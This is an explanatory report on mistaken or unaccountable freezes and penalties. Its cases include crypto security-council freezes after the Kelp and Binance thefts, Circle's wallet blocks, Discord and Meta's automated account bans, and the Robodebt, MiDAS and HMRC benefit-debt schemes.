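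On 13 May the judge postponed the next hearing and asked both sides for further arguments on several legal questions, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). She did so because Aave had not adequately explained how losses would build up if the restraint continued, according to Cointelegraph's *NY judge pushes back hearing for Aave's bid to unfreeze $71M in ETH*. She had not yet decided whether the victims or the creditors should get the money.

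Delegates had pointed out that some Aave users were paying interest every day the recovery stalled, which was some evidence of continuing losses. But the industry had found other money for the victims. DeFi United had raised more than 137,700 ether, worth nearly $327 million, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*, and the recovery plan included borrowing to cover the frozen portion, which few people with assets caught in a legal dispute could arrange.

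The English High Court has gone further than Judge Garnett and ordered the holder of such a power to use it. According to the law firm Travers Smith, some of the $320 million stolen from the Wormhole bridge in 2022 was in Oasis, a lending application whose operator could reach it only through a known weakness in the code. The court ordered the operator to exploit the weakness and recover the assets. In another English case, the claimant argued that Bitcoin's developers owed a duty to help the owners of stolen or inaccessible coins. The Court of Appeal did not finally decide the question, but Travers Smith's reading is that the answer depends on how much control a person has over the software. A council that can move anyone's funds should therefore expect legal requests to do so.

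### The second freeze

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The US government blames North Korea. Some of the money reached Arbitrum, where the council froze it at 8:08am Hong Kong time on 30 October, using the same temporary change to the Inbox. The freeze covered 8,426 ether, worth about $13 million at early December prices, and 74.6 million ARB.

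Binance asked for both on 5 November. The sponsors had clearly learned from the Kelp dispute. According to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a report from Taiwan, three Binance companies promised to cover, without limit, the legal costs and losses of the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, the network's developer. If a court order restricted the transfer, Binance would pause the proposal unless the court said otherwise. The delegates, who had asked for protection in the spring, are not named among those covered.

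The binding vote needed a quorum of 150 million ARB. By 2 December holders had cast 160.6 million in favour, with voting due to close on the 4th, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Approval would be followed by a further wait of at least 18 days, so Binance could not receive the assets before 22 December. The council had frozen them more than seven weeks before that date, within about a day of the theft.

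Binance has said that it will cover its customers' losses from an insurance fund and its own money, so a slow release mainly delays its own reimbursement. It also has the staff to write a proposal and the standing to get a hearing. If the council had instead traced the stolen money to the wrong address and frozen a shopkeeper's savings, the formal way to get them back would be the same seven-week procedure. The shopkeeper would have to win token holders' support to correct the council's mistake. According to 蕃新聞, a proposal needs the backing of at least a million ARB to reach the binding vote and at least 150 million to pass.

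### Orders sent to 23,500 bitcoin addresses

Arbitrum held only a small fraction of the stolen funds. By mid-November, more than $2.7 billion had been frozen in various places, according to *Binance Hack Money* (Stone, 2026), but that was less than half of the total. The hackers kept moving the rest. They converted about 80% of the stolen SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, into bitcoin to avoid freezes, according to a headline linked from 蕃新聞. Bitcoin has no security council, and no company can block an address on it.

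Binance obtained two orders dated 18 November from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own legal system. One was a worldwide freezing injunction that also demanded information. The other asserted Binance's ownership of the assets and required people to hand them over. Varghese, in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*, puts the amount at $6.5 billion. Binance's lawyers at Gibson Dunn had to deliver the orders to people whose names they did not know. They sent nearly worthless amounts of bitcoin, with notice of the orders attached, to about 23,500 addresses (Lyon, 2026, *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*).

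Lyon points out that the lawyers cannot physically freeze any bitcoin. The message warns that disobedience may be contempt of court, which is unlikely to deter a hacker in North Korea but matters a great deal to an exchange or payment company that later receives the coins. Gibson Dunn says it will keep updating a list of about 26,000 addresses linked to the hack so that businesses can block the assets as they arrive. The orders also required 18 companies, including the stablecoin issuer Circle, to keep stolen tokens frozen until a hearing on 1 December, according to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions* (2026).

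Separately, the US Justice Department had announced on 12 November that it had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Stone notes that this is part of the $2.7 billion already frozen. The department gave no date for returning the money and no procedure for claiming it. So by late November a company, two legal systems and token holders voting on the matter all had some say over parts of the same stolen funds, and each could hold assets much more easily than return them.

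A list of 26,000 addresses also has to be accurate for each one. Stolen coins pass through exchanges and other services before reaching new owners, some of whom will have had nothing to do with the theft. A business that automatically blocks every listed address relies on the tracing, much as Bank of America relied on its three indicators.

### Sixteen wallets and a sealed case

Circle issues USDC, a stablecoin (a token the issuer promises to exchange for a dollar), and can block any address from moving it. In March 2026, Circle froze 16 wallets that unrelated businesses used for daily payments. ZachXBT, a well-known independent investigator of cryptocurrency thefts, made the freezes public. At least one of the businesses had told him that the freezes stemmed from a sealed civil case in New York.

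On 25 March Circle released one of the wallets, which belonged to the website Goated.com and held about 131,000 USDC, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026). ZachXBT expected Circle to release more. He said the freeze might be "the single most incompetent freeze I have seen" in more than five years of investigations. Circle had not commented publicly on the wallets or confirmed its legal basis for freezing them.

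Most of this account comes from one angry investigator, and the court file might justify some of the 16 freezes. But the businesses could not see that file, so they could not know which allegation to answer. The quick release of Goated.com's wallet after the criticism suggests that nobody had looked at it carefully beforehand. A firm without a famous investigator on its side might have waited much longer. Bank of America similarly made an exception for customers whose complaints reached its executives through the press.

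ZachXBT blamed Circle for letting "literally any random federal judge" decide its freezes. This is harsh, because Circle faces penalties if it ignores a court. But a judge who hears only from the party requesting a freeze may not learn that an address belongs to a business with hundreds of customers, and Circle could have checked this and told the court. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the wallet maker MetaMask, complained of "No accountability. No responsibility. No recourse." The lack of recourse is the most serious of the three, because a business that cannot pay its customers may fail while it looks for someone to appeal to.

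Circle has also been in dispute with prosecutors in Wisconsin over returning tokens that it had frozen. Blocking an address keeps a thief from spending the tokens, but the issuer must take a further step to return them to the victim's wallet.

### When attackers get hold of the override

Drift, a trading platform on Solana, had a security council too. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the Kelp theft, attackers used that council's powers to drain about $285 million from the platform in twelve minutes.

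According to Travers Smith, the attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors in person at conferences in several countries, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to build trust. They eventually obtained from the council what the law firm calls the equivalent of a pre-signed "blank cheque". Solana allows transactions that do not expire, so one person can sign a transaction and another can submit it much later. Drift's rules also let administrative changes take effect as soon as they were approved.

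With administrative control, the attackers created a worthless token and traded it among themselves to inflate its price. Eisenberg had inflated the price of his collateral in a similar way, but he couldn't change Mango's limits as the attackers could change Drift's. They added their token to the list of accepted collateral, removed the withdrawal caps, and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals. The caps were meant to prevent this kind of drain, but the council's signatures were enough to remove them.

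Requiring several signatures protects a platform from one dishonest or careless member, but it helps much less if enough members sign something they don't understand. Neutron, another blockchain network, was cheaper to exploit. Attackers bought votes in its governance for $20,200, so they didn't need to deceive the sellers.

Public review makes such capture harder, at least for decisions that can wait. When Arbitrum's delegates were voting on the transfer to Aave LLC, cp0x, a participant in the proposal's public forum thread, *[Constitutional] AIP*, compared the proposal's text with the transaction that would carry it out. The amounts differed by 0.05 ether, about $100, or less than two parts in a million. Somebody first told cp0x that the figures matched, then checked again and apologised. The difference covered the network's fee. Nobody outside Drift had a similar chance to inspect what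 its council was signing.

An emergency freeze can't be reviewed this way, because a public proposal to freeze an address would alert the thief, who could then empty it. The better protection is to limit what the emergency signers can do. If a council can only freeze assets, attackers who capture it can cause delay and demand ransoms, but they can't take the assets. Drift's council could rewrite the rules for withdrawals, and Arbitrum's can rewrite core contracts. Stopping a thief doesn't require such wide power, though Arbitrum's council may need it to repair a serious bug.

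### What a freeze needs

The table compares four freezes, including the hold that Indian banks may place on suspected mule accounts from July 2027.

| Freeze | Grounds | Who decides | When it ends | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | No published criteria, according to critics | Nine of twelve council members | No end date | Token holders, in about 49 days |
| Circle, March 2026 | In a sealed court file | Circle, apparently because of the court case | No announced date | Circle |
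| New York restraining notice | A debtor's interest in the property | The creditors' lawyers, with the court's authority | After a year at most | A judge |
| Indian bank hold | Highly suspicious transactions | A senior person at the bank | Day 31, if no authority extends it and the bank's checks are satisfactory | The bank |

The criteria for a freeze should be set before an emergency, though they don't have to be as exact as code. A council could commit to freezing only the proceeds of a confirmed theft, traced to the address without a gap, and to leaving disputed trades to the courts. Members would still have to judge whether a case fits, but the owner of a frozen address would know what to disprove.

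The owner also needs to be told about the freeze and the reasons for it. Like a public vote, this notice has to come after the freeze, because a warning would let the owner move the funds first, but it can come within minutes. Not knowing the owner's name is a poor excuse for failing to give notice, since Gibson Dunn contacted 23,500 addresses whose owners it could not identify.

Identifiable people have to answer for a decision to freeze funds. Arbitrum publishes the names of its council members, so a person with a grievance knows whom to contact. The names are just as useful to attackers, as Drift's contributors found when attackers posing as a friendly trading firm repeatedly approached them at conferences. Limiting the council's power is a better way to manage this risk than keeping its members secret, because secrecy also hides them from the people they have wronged.

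Deadlines for freezes are harder to set well on a blockchain than at a bank. When an Indian bank lifts a hold, the money returns to a customer whose identity it has checked. If Arbitrum's freeze had lapsed after 30 days, $71 million would have gone back to the thief. A rule could instead require whoever wants the freeze to continue to start a case before the deadline. KelpDAO's victims could have done so easily, since they had organised within a week. If nobody started a case, that would be some evidence that the council had frozen the wrong address.

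Finally, the release process has to be workable for the smallest owner a freeze might catch. A named reviewer could lift a mistaken freeze within days on proof of ownership, with the full vote reserved for transferring disputed assets to a new owner. The New York statute adds a useful incentive by requiring creditors to compensate the owner for damage if the specific property they restrain belongs to someone other than their debtor.

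## How automated moderation bans the wrong account

When a social media company suspends an account, it usually freezes it first, leaving the photographs, messages and followers in place. If the owner doesn't win an appeal, the company may delete everything. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disables billions of accounts a year, according to McConnell's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. McConnell is a member of the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. He thinks many of these bans are entirely legitimate and many others are "inexplicable".

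An account goes through several stages before deletion. First, software finds something suspicious in a post or in the account's behavior. If the evidence passes a threshold, the company removes the post and may record a strike against the account. Enough strikes lead to a ban, and some violations lead to one immediately. The ban may then extend to the owner's other accounts. A mistake at the first stage can still lead to deletion because each stage mostly accepts the result of the one before.

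### Matching pictures

The simplest kind of detection compares each upload with a bank of pictures that people have already identified as illegal or against the rules. Anyone could evade a search for exact copies by cropping the picture slightly, so matching software usually reduces a picture to a short string of numbers that changes little after small edits, and treats two pictures with similar strings as a match. Unrelated pictures can also have similar strings, particularly if both are simple.

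Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts between May and early July 2026 after false matches. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) describes a user who says they posted a screenshot from the video game Minecraft and were permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material. Dellinger attributes all the bans to pictures containing grids, such as chessboards, but GMX quotes Discord's chief technology officer as saying that grids caused only about 200 of them, all in one weekend, and that other harmless pictures caused the rest.

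Discord had expected some false matches. Its software should have paused a user's uploads while a member of staff looked at the picture, the company said in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). A bug made the software ban the account instead. The same bug stopped it from lifting the ban automatically, even after a review had cleared the account, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026).

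The reviewers may therefore have judged every chessboard correctly, but the software imposed the penalty before they looked and ignored their decisions. Discord nevertheless stated that a person "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". Discord had designed the process that way, but the software had not followed that design for two months.

The bug affected roughly one user in 24,000, too few to stand out in overall figures. Discord admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner. It could have done so by counting the accounts that the software banned even though reviewers had cleared them, a number that should always be close to zero. The company says it has restored every affected user's account, but users of the social network X dispute this in a note they attached to its announcement.

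### Scoring posts and behaviour

Matching finds only pictures that somebody has seen before. For new material, platforms use classifiers, often with two thresholds. A post with a very high score comes down automatically, one in the middle goes to a human reviewer, and one with a low score stays up.

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* gives an example from Brazil, where an Instagram user posted a picture with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms to raise awareness of the disease. Five of the photographs showed nipples, which Meta's rules allow for medical and educational purposes. A nudity classifier correctly detected the nipples but failed to apply this exception and removed the post, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta later improved its software's ability to use text in images. Over 30 days in early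 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

A large language model can process the picture, the caption and the written rule together, so it has a better chance of applying such an exception. It helps less when a post's meaning depends on something outside the post, such as whether two friends are joking.

Classifiers can also score an account's behaviour, so owners may lose their accounts without having posted anything objectionable. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of protest. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day Meta said its security systems had detected "a Claude tool", software based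 on Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. It admitted its automated protections had made a mistake.

Sudden bursts of activity are a reasonable sign of a bot, but a protest movement also produces them on its busiest day. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, though its administrators couldn't use it for several hours. Meta reversed this ban much faster than most of those described so far, but it could not restore the time the organisers lost that afternoon.

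### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1% seriously violate its rules. Its system catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else.

| | Violators | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Flagged | 95,000 | 99,900 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 99,800,100 |

The system correctly clears 99.9% of innocent users, and its false positive rate is a tenth of that of the bank's fraud classifier in the earlier example. But slightly more than half of the people it flags are innocent. If the platform automatically bans every flagged account, it bans 99,900 innocent people.

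The share of wrong flags rises as the violation gets rarer. If only 0.01% of accounts break the rule, the same system catches 9,500 violators and flags 99,990 innocent users, so 91% of its flags are wrong. This may partly explain why so many people say Meta banned them for child sexual exploitation. Many of them wrote to the Oversight Board about its first case on a banned account, according to the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Few users commit this offence, and a platform afraid of missing an offender has good reason to set a low threshold. Guilty people also deny such accusations, so the comments can't show how often Meta was wrong.

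Error rates per post are much lower than error rates per account. A user who posts 1,000 times a year gives a classifier 1,000 chances to make a mistake. To wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of such users each year, the classifier can misjudge only about one harmless post in a million.

The Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for content moderation, say that companies should automate suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, urges companies to adopt them. But "accuracy" could mean either of two numbers in this example. The system is right about 99.9% of innocent users, but only 49% of its flags are correct. A company deciding whether to ban people without human review needs to know the second number.

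At five minutes per flag, eight or nine people could check all 194,900 flags in a year, which is about 16,000 hours of work. Meta could not do the same for every account it disables, since a billion checks would take more than 40,000 staff. But many disabled accounts are presumably fakes that spammers created in bulk, with no friends and no history. A platform could leave those to software and have people check the bans on accounts that somebody has used for years.

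### Strikes and immediate bans

For most violations, Meta removes the post and may add a strike instead of banning the account immediately. Strikes expire after a year. The first usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Meta bans accounts that collect enough strikes, with a separate threshold for "severe" strikes.

Requiring several strikes before a ban protects innocent users best when the classifier's mistakes are independent. Suppose a classifier misjudges one harmless post in 100, and the platform bans an account after five strikes. If the mistakes were independent, a person who posted five times would have a one in ten billion chance of a ban. But they are not, because a classifier tends to misjudge similar posts in the same way. A breast cancer charity may post similar pictures every week, and a classifier that misjudges the first will probably misjudge the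 others. The Oversight Board also warns that automation can add violations so quickly that they disable an account, perhaps before the owner can contest any of them.

Meta's strike system does not protect a user accused of a violation that the company considers "egregious", such as child sexual exploitation or a credible threat of violence, because one such violation is enough for a permanent ban.

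The Board's first account case, decided in June 2026, was about Meta's permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The account was close to the strike threshold but hadn't reached it, so Meta's experts relied on the rule for egregious violations. The Board agreed that the threats justified the ban, but criticised how Meta handles accounts in general.

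One of the Board's criticisms, McConnell writes, was that the difference between "severe" and "egregious" violations was unclear and often contradictory. The distinction matters because a severe violation may add a strike, while an egregious one ends the account. Neither a human moderator nor a language model can apply it consistently if the company hasn't made it clear.

The Board also objected to the lack of intermediate penalties. Facebook suspends repeat offenders for increasing periods, but Instagram only stops them from broadcasting live. Meta had imposed this restriction on the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, although the five posts it referred to the Board were ordinary posts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* points out that accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers can't broadcast live anyway. The Board suggested making an account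 read-only for a set period.

A posting suspension of a few weeks would make false positives less harmful, because a wrongly accused user would keep everything else. Without that option, a moderator who suspects a grave violation but isn't sure has to choose between a permanent ban and a penalty that many users won't notice.

This case is weak evidence about automated bans because the ban was not automated. Meta chose the case itself, its internal experts had looked at the account, and the threats were plain. The evidence of wrongful bans comes from the more than 750 public comments, mostly written by people with a grievance. These comments are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often.

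The case also shows the harm of missing a real violation. Meta didn't review either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Raising the threshold for enforcement to spare innocent users would leave more people in her position, unless the company also gets better at distinguishing innocent users from violators.

### From one account to all of them

Meta also disabled the man's linked accounts, two of which had targeted the journalist too. This makes sense for a stalker, who could otherwise continue from another account. But if the original ban is a mistake, the user wrongly loses the linked accounts as well.

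Charles Fossett-Lee runs a children's gym in Santa Barbara. Meta took down the gym's Facebook and Instagram accounts, a personal account, and an Instagram account for Fossett-Lee's husky, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*. The reason given was child sexual exploitation. The dog's account was most likely removed only because it had the same owner.

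Some commenters told the Board that they had opened new accounts to buy Meta Verified, a subscription that advertises round-the-clock human support, but got no meaningful help. Others said that Meta then disabled their new accounts too, because banned users may not open another one. This rule is sensible for real offenders, but it cuts innocent users off from a support channel they might have paid for.

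A company can also punish an account's owner for material a hacker posted, even when its software has identified the material correctly. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. Meta (2026) describes a newer system that prevented one takeover by linking a login from an unfamiliar place with a changed password and edits to the profile. If Meta checked for these signs before every ban, it could lock the hacker out and keep the account for its owner.

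### Meta's move to AI

Meta described that system in March 2026, when it announced that it would hand much more enforcement to AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to switch only where AI had consistently outperformed its current methods. It said that in early tests AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report that Wallace cites. Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight.

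The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises a July New York Times report on several people who had lost their accounts, including Rodney. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion because of fraud and deception. Meta never said which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused. "All your information will be permanently deleted," the notice read. "You cannot request another review of this decision."

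Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised with Meta.

The second point is partly fair, because if older tools made these mistakes, the cases are not evidence that the new ones are bad. But the older tools were also AI, according to 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation. So Meta was already letting software ban established businesses before it introduced the new tools. The reply also doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

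Converting the 13% figure into a number of wrongful bans requires knowing how often the human staff were wrong. In the example of 100 million accounts, 13% fewer false flags would still leave about 87,000 innocent users among the flagged, while a 60% reduction, as in the solicitation test, would leave about 40,000. The 13% figure also compares AI with people, whereas users like Hanson would want to know how the new tools compare with the old ones. And it groups all mistakes together, although wrongly removing a comment does far less damage than wrongly deleting a business.

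An average can also hide large differences between languages. According to EFF, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the previous ones covered about 80 languages. Speakers of the added languages may benefit most, but if Meta employs few staff who can read their posts, it would also find their wrongful bans the hardest to notice.

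The new tools are probably better overall, since a language model that reads captions should make fewer mistakes than a classifier that looks for nipples. But if the same model, or a similar one, also decides the appeal, it is likely to repeat the misreading. As a system makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of those that remain will be ones it can't recognise.

### Who makes the final decision

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that expert teams handle high-impact decisions "like making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". The company's other announcement that month says only that people will "continue to play a key role" in such appeals. That wording might cover an employee who audits a sample of the software's decisions but doesn't decide any appeals.

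Users' reports are hard to reconcile with the stronger version. On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports. She could reach only chatbots, which couldn't help. A reader of AARP, the American organisation for older people, also received a permanent ban within minutes of appealing.

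Hanson waited a week, which is long enough for a person to have read her appeal, but a few minutes hardly is. People may decide only the appeals that get through an automated first stage. If so, when software closes an appeal for good, the final decision was made by software, whatever Meta calls it. Meta could clear this up by telling each user whether a person had read the appeal. The Board wants platforms to disclose how they use AI in reviews and penalties, but it has no authority to hear appeals from banned users, and its recommendations don't bind Meta.

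Meta can provide human review quickly when it has a strong enough reason. In October 2026 Brazil's electoral court ordered it to treat both presidential candidates equally and threatened a daily fine of about $98,000. Meta then told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Fossett-Lee needed a television station's help to get the gym's accounts back, and Rodney made no progress until the New York Times intervened.

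Making account recovery easier for everyone creates a security risk, because a thief with a convincing story can use the same support system to take someone else's account. In May, hackers used Meta's customer service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. This risk is a good reason to check the identity of anyone who asks for an account back, but it doesn't justify closing an appeal in minutes.

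The final stage is deletion. In January, Levi Beers lost a Facebook account that held years of messages with his wife, according to his comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). Meta gave him no case number that could help anyone trace the decision. He asked the Board to recommend letting banned users export their data unless there is a lawful reason to refuse. Other commenters said they could not download theirs. Meta should not return illegal images to someone it banned for posting them, but that does not justify withholding family messages.

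Meta says it cannot restore accounts that it disabled for severe violations, according to TechRound. But it restored the gym's accounts despite the accusation of child exploitation, so refusing to restore an account must be a choice at first. Restoration becomes impossible once Meta erases the data. Users who delete their own accounts have 30 days to change their minds.

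## Automated debts and fraud findings by public agencies

A person with an unemployment claim cannot take it to another government, the way someone who loses an Instagram account can move to another platform. An agency that decides it has overpaid someone can also often keep part of their future benefits or take their tax refund without going to court first. Since 2013, agencies in Australia, Michigan and the United Kingdom have each used computer matching to challenge payments to tens or hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

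### Dividing a year by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on the amount they reported. The tax office also had records of their earnings, but usually as one total for a longer period. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a judgment approving compensation for the victims, explains that the scheme spread this total evenly over the period and compared the result with the reported earnings.

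Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and earns A$1,300 in each of the other 13. She earns A$16,900 in the year, which is A$650 a fortnight when divided by 26. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. (The real rates were more complicated.)

| Per fortnight | While unemployed | While working |
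|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$1,300 |
| Correct benefit | A$500 | A$0 |
| Earnings the system assumes | A$650 | A$650 |
| Benefit on that assumption | A$250 | A$250 |
| Apparent error | A$250 too much | A$250 too little |

She reported her earnings honestly and received A$6,500, the correct amount. Averaging her earnings makes each of the 13 payments look A$250 too high, so she appears to owe A$3,250. The same assumption implies that she should have received A$250 in every fortnight she worked, which would cancel the debt, but she had stopped claiming by then. If the agency recalculates only the benefits it has paid, it finds the apparent overpayments but misses the amounts it would owe her for the other fortnights.

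Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the official inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits have incomes that vary. Students are particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. If someone finishes a degree in November and starts a full-time job in January, both fall in the same Australian tax year.

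In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be unlawful because the law required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

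In the 2026 judgment, Justice Jonathan Beach quotes the finding of a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who had since served as prime minister, rejected the criticism. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, his successor, Anthony Albanese, quoted the inquiry's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

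### When nobody answers the letter

When the government found a discrepancy, it first wrote to the person and asked for information to explain it. If the person did not provide enough, the government relied on the averaged figure and demanded repayment. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Someone who received a letter in late 2016 might have needed payslips from a job that ended six years earlier. A person who never saw the letter because they had moved house ended up with the same debt as someone who read it but could not explain the discrepancy.

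The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, taking the money from future benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Some people who received letters had been overpaid. The 2026 settlement has a category for those whose properly recalculated debts were at least as large as the amount the government had taken. A discrepancy between two sets of records was a reasonable ground for an inquiry, but the government was wrong to treat its own estimate as the amount owed.

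### Rulings that changed one debt at a time

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which looked at the facts again and could replace the department's decision with its own. Bill Shorten, who was the minister for government services when the inquiry reported, says in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, rejected the method in several rulings in 2017.

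The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, could comply with such a ruling by changing one person's debt. It did not appeal, and it kept using the method for everybody else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that first-tier rulings on benefits were not published, whereas an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the case public. Other recipients therefore had no easy way of learning that somebody with the same kind of debt had won.

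Not all the tribunal's members agreed with Carney. The Canberra Times reports that 114 decisions accepted averaging, so officials could have had an honest reason to think he was wrong. In that case they should have appealed, which could eventually have brought the question before a court. But the department had little incentive to appeal. Accepting a defeat cost little because the average debt was about A$4,000, while losing in court could have ended a scheme that the government expected to save more than A$1 billion.

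Some officials did not know what the tribunal had decided. Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews, the stage before the tribunal. She told the inquiry she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recounts the inquiry's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or telling senior staff about important ones.

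Robodebt ended after people took it to the Federal Court. In November 2019, as a class action was starting and Deanna Amato's separate case was close to a hearing, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. It then conceded in Amato's case that her debt had no legal basis.

The underlying problem continued after Robodebt. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by another method of assigning earnings to fortnights. According to the Ombudsman, the department announced two months later that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's. This time the department at least made its position public, so people with such debts could find out about the disagreement.

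### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already automated findings of fraud, a more serious accusation than overpayment. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), launched in October 2013, could make these findings without human involvement. An overpayment can be an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency, but fraud requires intent, which wage records do not show.

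MiDAS checked claims for conflicts with information from employers. It could spread wages evenly over a three-month quarter, which produced the same kind of error as in Australia. Someone who was unemployed in January and working in March appeared to have hidden earnings in January. The system then sent a short multiple-choice questionnaire, sometimes to an online account that the person had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the person did not answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud.

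The agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $2,000 became a demand for $10,000 before interest. It seized tax refunds and garnished wages, requiring employers to send it part of the person's pay. Some people had not had a hearing and first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money.

The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that about 93% were wrong. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake, but that would not have justified the penalty. The agency also reviewed a separate group of fraud findings in which its staff had played some part, and found that 44% were wrong. The error rate may have been lower because staff caught some of the computer's errors, or because they handled stronger cases.

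By 2017 Michigan had refunded about $21 million. People who also wanted compensation had to sue, and in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* the state argued that they had missed a six-month filing period that began when the agency sent its notices. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the period began when the agency took their property, which matters to anyone who never saw a notice. In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that the plaintiffs could seek damages for violations of due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after it started using MiDAS.

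### Flights without a return

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, made similar mistakes in 2025, even though it had tested its method first. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. Most don't have to confirm that they still qualify until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC may keep receiving the benefit for years. To find such families, HMRC asked the Home Office which claimants had flown out of the country and apparently stayed away for at least 12 weeks.

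The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes several flaws in the records. The records came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who had booked a flight and stayed at home. One mother appeared to have taken a flight when she was in hospital with sepsis, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. A family that flew to France and came back by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border.

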